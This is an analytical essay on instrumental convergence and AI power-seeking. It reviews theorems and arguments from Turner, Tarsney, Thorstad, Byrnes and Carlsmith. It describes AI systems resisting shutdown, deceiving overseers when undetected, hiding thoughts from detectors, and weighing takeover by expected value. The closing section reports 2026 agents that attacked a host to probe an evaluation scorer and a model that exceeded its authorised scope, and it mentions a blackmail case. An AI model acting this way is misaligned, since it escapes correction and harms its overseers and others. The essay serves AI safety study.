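In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives" to improve themselves, protect themselves, keep their goals and acquire resources. He expected these to appear unless someone explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because those things make success more likely for a wide range of goals and situations. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and an agent can pursue something without one, as most adults do when they file tax returns to stay out of trouble.

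Bostrom lists five instrumental goals: survival, keeping one's present final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. They have exceptions. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy if others with the same goal carry on. An agent with reliable advisers may not need greater intelligence itself. Bostrom also gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

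Even a modest goal can create an unlimited demand for resources. Suppose a machine's goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check that it counted correctly, and then to check again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the machine will keep checking if doing so carries no penalty and no other action serves its goal better.

These goals are instrumental, so they aren't values in the sense of a standard for ranking outcomes. A machine that protects itself only to make paperclips will let someone melt it down if that yields more paperclips. But people who stand between a machine and the resources it needs may care more about its instrumental goals than its final one.

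### Why most goals favour staying on

Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one end state, or stay on, which lets it choose later among three others: making paperclips, planting trees or counting sand. We don't know its goal, so we draw a value for each of the four end states independently from the same distribution, such as a random number between 0 and 1. Each state is equally likely to have the highest value, so switching off is best in a quarter of cases and staying on in three quarters. If staying on led to 99 end states, it would be best in 99% of cases.

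Counting gives the same answer. The values 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four states in 24 different orders. Switching off gets the highest value in 6 of them, and one of the other states gets it in the remaining 18.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general result of this kind. They used a standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. By "most" goals they mean most ways of reshuffling a given set of rewards among the states. Their main theorem concerns an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so all that matters is where it ends up.

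Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run outcomes the agent could reach. Suppose that D contains a copy of D′, meaning that swapping the labels of some states would turn D′ into part of D. Suppose also that the agent's other worthwhile outcomes share no states with D or D′. Then, whatever rewards we start with, at least as many ways of reshuffling them among the states favour D over D′ as favour D′ over D.

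In the example, D is the three end states that the agent can reach by staying on, and D′ is the switched-off state. The proof pairs each goal that favours switching off with a different goal that favours staying on, made by swapping the value of being off with the value of planting trees. Goals that favour switching off therefore can't be in the majority. The theorem guarantees only this, which is weaker than three quarters. A follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli (2022), *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, includes a quantitative version of the theorem.

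Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to achieve goals from there. For a very patient agent this comes to

Power(*s*) = average over reward functions *R* of the best long-run average reward that the agent can get from *s* under *R*

If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the switched-off state has a power of 0.5, because the agent can get only that state's reward, which is 0.5 on average. A state from which it can choose among three end states has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

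Their theory applies to the video game Pac-Man, where ghosts can kill the player. Most ways of rewarding the game's states make it best to stay alive, even though most of them are very different from the game's real scoring. Power-seeking in this sense can also be harmless. A robot in a room with a vase will tend not to break the vase immediately, because it can still do so later but can't repair a broken one.

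Whether an agent tends to stay on depends on its patience as well as its skill. An agent that cares only about the next moment compares the state right after switching off with the state right after staying on. If the values of both states come from the same distribution, each is better half the time, so the agent has no tendency to stay on.

### From most goals to likely goals

The theorem has the same limitation as the orthogonality thesis, because a count of possible goals doesn't tell us which ones developers will produce. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reshufflings of rewards may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Suppose engineers give the switched-off state a value of 10 and every other state a value between 0 and 1. Their agent will always switch itself off, even though most reshufflings of those values would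 make it stay on.

The theorem is also about perfect planners, though Turner and Tadepalli extended it to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. Applying it to a trained system requires a further assumption. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), the theory predicts power-seeking to the extent that the system optimises the reward it was trained on. A program that learned Pong by repeating whatever won may not meet this condition, because it may not optimise anything.

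Philosophers have also questioned how much an agent's skill at planning implies about its goals. According to Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), J. Dmitri Gallow argued in 2024 that some goals are convergent but power isn't one of them. Tarsney adds that Gallow mainly finds a lack of support for convergence on power, and doesn't claim to disprove it.

Tarsney thinks the thesis contains some truth. He models ignorance about an agent's goal by choosing its utility function at random, in a way that treats all outcomes alike and rules none out. He finds that power, on several definitions, is then a convergent instrumental goal. But he proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options. Suppose a machine could gain either a steel company, which would help it make paperclips, or the friendship of twenty senators, who would help it change the law. Neither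 option gives it everything the other does, so we can't predict which it will choose without knowing its goal.

The prediction is firmer when absolute power is available. An agent that could bring about any outcome could do whatever the steel company or the senators would have let it do, so it has no reason to prefer either of them to absolute power. Instrumental convergence is therefore most informative about the machines people fear most, and least informative about the ordinary choices of a system with limited opportunities. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument for catastrophe, partly because it is unclear whether such tendencies will be hard to train out.

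*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that an agent won't necessarily do something just because it would help the agent achieve its goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want a monthly salary but very few want to rule the world, so he says that anyone predicting a catastrophe must show that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

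A machine might give some weight to human welfare and still sacrifice it. Thorstad calls one way this could happen "rapid swamping". Suppose a machine gains one point per paperclip and loses a billion points if it disempowers humanity. The penalty won't restrain it if taking over would let it make a trillion more paperclips. The bank robber's scruples work differently if no amount of money would outweigh them.

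Thorstad doubts that developers will build machines with such lopsided goals. He accepts that training often produces goals slightly different from the intended ones. For example, one agent trained to open chests with keys came to collect keys for their own sake and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But he points out that this system was very simple. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

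That answer is good evidence that the model has moral knowledge, which few people doubt, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it had laboratories and a score to maximise. Thorstad is right that attributing the extreme goals to a model requires a separate argument, but a model's description of its plans can't show that it lacks those goals.

### Byrnes's argument that search is ruthless

Byrnes, who proposed that an inborn approval reward keeps most people decent, makes such an argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). He predicts that, unless someone invents a way to prevent it, artificial superintelligence will lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its ends, and won't care whether anyone lives or dies.

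He doesn't think that all minds tend to be like this. His argument is about how a machine could do something as difficult as running an innovative company for years or founding a new science. Random actions would practically never succeed, so there must be some explanation of how the machine finds the right ones. In outline:

1. A machine that does such things must either search for actions that achieve its aims or imitate people.
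2. Search makes an agent ruthless unless something prevents it.
3. Going far beyond human knowledge requires search.
4. Therefore a superintelligence will be ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it.

Byrnes says language models get nearly all their ability from imitating people in pretraining. Since most people aren't ruthless, he doesn't expect these models to be ruthless by default. If they continue to rely on imitation, he thinks they will never become superintelligent and some other kind of AI will. If developers find a way to take them far beyond human knowledge, he thinks they will do it by adding powerful search, which will make the models ruthless too.

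The argument depends mostly on its second premise. A planner picks whichever plan scores highest, even if its designers never considered it. If they give it the goal of making someone happy, the highest-scoring plan may be to drug him by force. If they penalise it for lying, it may learn only to avoid getting caught. Byrnes says that people who worked on planning programs and reinforcement learning before language models became dominant will recognise this behaviour. He doesn't mind it in machines that play chess or design chips.

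Ruthlessness in this sense means having no other values that would limit how a goal is pursued, so Byrnes's conclusion is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. He claims that strong search exposes whatever the designers left out of the standard, so a small omission can have terrible results.

### Are search and imitation the only options?

When readers asked why there should be only two methods, Byrnes accepted that conventional programming can also do impressive things. He doubts it could produce a superintelligence, and thinks he would have heard of any other promising approach. This is a reasonable guess by someone who follows the field, but it doesn't rule out methods nobody has invented yet.

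One reader suggested that a model could think for a long time, write down its best ideas and then train on them. Byrnes replied that it would also train on its mistakes, become more confident in them and build on them later. Even infrequent mistakes can matter. If each round had a 1% chance of adding an error that later rounds relied on, the chance of completing 100 rounds without one would be about 37%.

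Something would have to correct the errors, and Byrnes thinks it must amount to an objective that the system comes to maximise. I think this conflates correcting beliefs with correcting choices about what to pursue. A system can test its beliefs by experiment and keep only those that predict the results, which improves its forecasts without rewarding deception. Another reader similarly argued that people constantly learn from surprising observations, which seems to be neither imitation nor a dangerous pursuit of goals. But a system that works on its own for centuries must also decide which problems to study and which plans to keep, and experiments alone can't determine what is worth doing.

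### Does search have to be ruthless?

Several objections concern what a planner can take into account when it scores plans. One commenter pointed out that a planner scores its own internal picture of the world rather than the world itself, and that this picture can include learned concepts such as honesty, loyalty and obedience. A machine could plan very well and still give a low score to any plan it recognised as a betrayal.

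The same commenter saw a difficulty with this, because better search can make a machine less honest without changing its concept of honesty. Suppose one plan in a thousand is dishonest, but the machine classifies it as honest because its concept of honesty is slightly wrong. If the machine considers 10 plans, it has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan. If it considers 10,000, it will almost certainly find at least one, and if cheating improves the outcome, that plan may well get the highest score.

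But the commenter noted that errors of this kind also make a machine less capable. If an engineer's planning program exploits mistakes in its own model of steel, its bridges will fall down. Any agent that works well in the real world must have some way to avoid plans that look good only because of an error, and the same method might protect its concept of honesty. The parallel is imperfect because a collapsed bridge reveals the error in the machine's model, whereas a successful lie may never be discovered.

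Another reader argued that training could favour real honesty. Someone who pretended to care about his friends but exploited them whenever he could get away with it would probably do badly, because people are good at noticing. If developers watched an AI system closely and punished deception heavily, following the rules might earn it more reward than looking for chances to break them.

Byrnes replied that a ruthless agent will act honestly whenever honesty earns the most reward, and can still cheat when no one will find out. On this view, reward gives the honest agent no advantage and probably favours the ruthless one. He also doubts that keeping up a pretence takes much mental effort, since people easily switch between discussing the characters in a television series and the actors who play them.

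The reply assumes that the ruthless agent can tell when it is safe to cheat. Suppose an agent gains 10 extra points by cheating if nobody notices and loses 1,000 if someone does. Cheating raises its expected score only when the chance of discovery is below about 1%. An agent that often judges 5% risks to be 1% risks will lose more than it gains, and training will favour an honest agent over it. As agents get better at judging these risks, the advantage of being honest shrinks unless the overseers improve too.

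Researchers might also look for deception inside the network. Byrnes accepts that this could matter, and says his argument about copying honest behaviour assumes they can't. But he expects that they would find deception, and that retraining the system in the same way would produce it again. If they instead used their detector in training, they might teach the system to hide its thoughts.

People are the most obvious counterexample to the second premise. They plan well enough to have built a civilisation, yet most care about others. Byrnes illustrates this with Alice, a retired nurse snowed in with her dying daughter. Nobody will ever know how she behaves, but he predicts that more than nine in ten people in her place would comfort the daughter.

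He doesn't regard this as a refutation, because he attributes people's kindness to innate drives such as approval reward, and programmers would have to find a substitute for those drives. He thinks a substitute probably exists but isn't certain, because becoming kind may require growing up in a human body, among people and at human speed, which would be impractical for a machine.

This makes the second premise much weaker than it first sounds. Byrnes accepts that a powerful planner can be kind, but claims that nobody knows how to build one. That claim is about the current state of research, and it could become false while planners remain just as skilled.

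### Going beyond human knowledge

To test the third premise, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He asks whether they would make progress comparable to that of humans, who started with no science and invented writing, mathematics and industry without outside help. He thinks today's kind of model could not. This standard is demanding, and a model that proved a new theorem by drawing on human mathematics would not meet it.

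A reader objected that a perfect imitator of humans would invent new things, because humans do. Byrnes answered that models imitate what people know better than they imitate how people learn. A model might write convincingly as Joe today, or as Joe after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. But he doesn't think it can imitate Joe's learning well enough to invent a new field.

The more important objection is that models might learn human-like values from imitation and keep them through later reinforcement learning. One reader put the chance of getting "nice AIs" this way above 50%, if developers trained for good character from the start and kept doing so. Byrnes replied that a system that learns for centuries must keep changing its network, until nearly everything in it comes from the new training and the kindness it learned from human text is gone.

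Developers could respond by mixing lessons in good character into the new training. Suppose each century adds as much training as the model originally received. After nine centuries, the original training is a tenth of the total. But if a fifth of each century's training concerns character, character lessons remain a fifth of all the training added since the original. The model might also interpret new experience in light of the values it already has, as people do, and so reinforce them.

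The amount of each kind of training a model has had is a poor measure of its influence, so neither side can settle the question by comparing amounts. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of insecure code, a minute fraction of what it had learned from, was enough to change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. A small amount of character training could likewise preserve good values, or a small amount of training with badly designed rewards could ruin them.

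Byrnes described two results that would count against his view. He would definitely be confused if a company trained a language model from scratch by rewarding correct answers, with no imitation at all, and got a system that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if reinforcement learning went so far that a model's written reasoning no longer resembled any language and the model still behaved well. These are useful tests because they separate learning by reward from learning by imitation, which developers normally combine.

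### Strange motives and safe behaviour

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about machines whose motives are unlike ours. He accepts that a machine with slightly wrong long-term goals would create a worthless future if it pursued them with enough power. But he thinks developers should aim to build machines that follow instructions safely, which he expects to leave more room for error. Similarly, an image classifier can make mistakes no human would make and still be reliable enough to use.

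He divides an AI system's reasons for and against seizing power into four: how satisfied it is with its best legitimate option, how much it wants what power would bring, how much it fears failure, and how averse it is to the actions involved. Suppose that doing its job is worth 50 points to a system, a successful takeover 100 and a failed one −100, and that it counts 20 points against any attempt because of what it would have to do. If an attempt would succeed 60% of the time, it is worth

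0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) − 20 = 0

and the system keeps working. If success is certain, an attempt is worth 100 − 20 = 80 and the system makes one. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares treat takeover as almost free, so that any long-term ambition is enough to tip the balance. He expects people to be able to restrict the options of less powerful systems, and in that case moderate aversions may be enough.

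The aversions that matter most to him apply to actions, not to their results. An agent with a rule against lying refuses to lie now, even if refusing will lead it to tell five lies tomorrow, whereas an agent trying to minimise its total number of lies would tell the one today. Similarly, a machine trying to follow as many instructions as possible would resist an order to shut down, because it could follow no more afterwards, but a machine whose only criterion is whether its present action follows its instructions would obey.

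Yudkowsky has argued that powerful agents will abandon such rules, because an agent without a single lasting utility function can lose money as Parfit's man does. Carlsmith replies that an agent can have consistent preferences at each moment and still keep its rule. Even if the rule sometimes leaves the agent worse off, the loss may be small. He observes that people who want to succeed usually gain more from charisma and energy than from making their preferences perfectly consistent.

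Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different worry in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, on their book's website. An AI system with odd drives may be helpful in ordinary conditions only because those drives happen to produce helpful behaviour there, and it might much prefer other conditions. They therefore look at unusual cases, including one in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail. Carlsmith replies that if we learn from the cases where models behave badly in new situations, we should also learn from the many where they behave well. He adds that the bad cases so far mostly involve recognisable aims, such as finishing a task or being helpful, not alien ones.

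His proposal doesn't remove the danger that Byrnes describes. Companies will want machines that pursue results over months or years, and a machine that must earn money without breaking the law will earn less than one that can break it unnoticed. The better a machine is at planning, the more likely it is to find something harmful that its rules permit. Carlsmith concedes this, and says that strange motives make it harder to predict how a rule will apply in a new situation. He calls it extremely dangerous to trust that machines with alien drives and more intelligence than ours will turn down chances to seize power.

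Byrnes and Carlsmith are partly discussing different AI systems. Byrnes thinks today's language models pose basically no risk of human extinction, and he worries about superintelligence. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with systems in between, which he hopes can help people make the next generation safe. They disagree about whether a rule that holds under moderate search will still hold as search becomes more powerful.

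### Agents that overstepped in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

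Instrumental convergence could explain the agents' interest in the scorer. Knowing how a scorer works is useful to any agent that wants a high score, whatever its reason, just as money is useful to people with very different plans. A skilled planner might work this out for itself during a task.

The reward used in training could equally explain why the agents looked for the scorer. If finding out how answers would be scored had often led to higher scores, reinforcement learning would have strengthened the habit, and the agents might have searched out of habit, not as part of a plan. They might also have come to value high scores for their own sake, like the reward-seeking model that Anthropic trained. And because they were language models, their training text included a great deal about hackers, whose behavior they may have imitated.

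GPT-6.1 Astra's test results are also hard to interpret. A model might exceed its authority because it calculates that doing so will help, because training rewarded it for finishing tasks regardless of how, or because it misunderstands what it is allowed to do. A more capable model can also find more ways to overstep, so it might overstep more often than an older model with the same values.

In both of the 2026 cases, the agents gained their skill and their habits from the same training. To separate planning skill from reward, researchers could train two equally capable agents, one on tasks where investigating the scorer increased the agent's reward and the other on tasks where it never did, and then give both a new task where investigating would help. Planning skill would be the better explanation if both agents investigated, and reward would be if only the first did.
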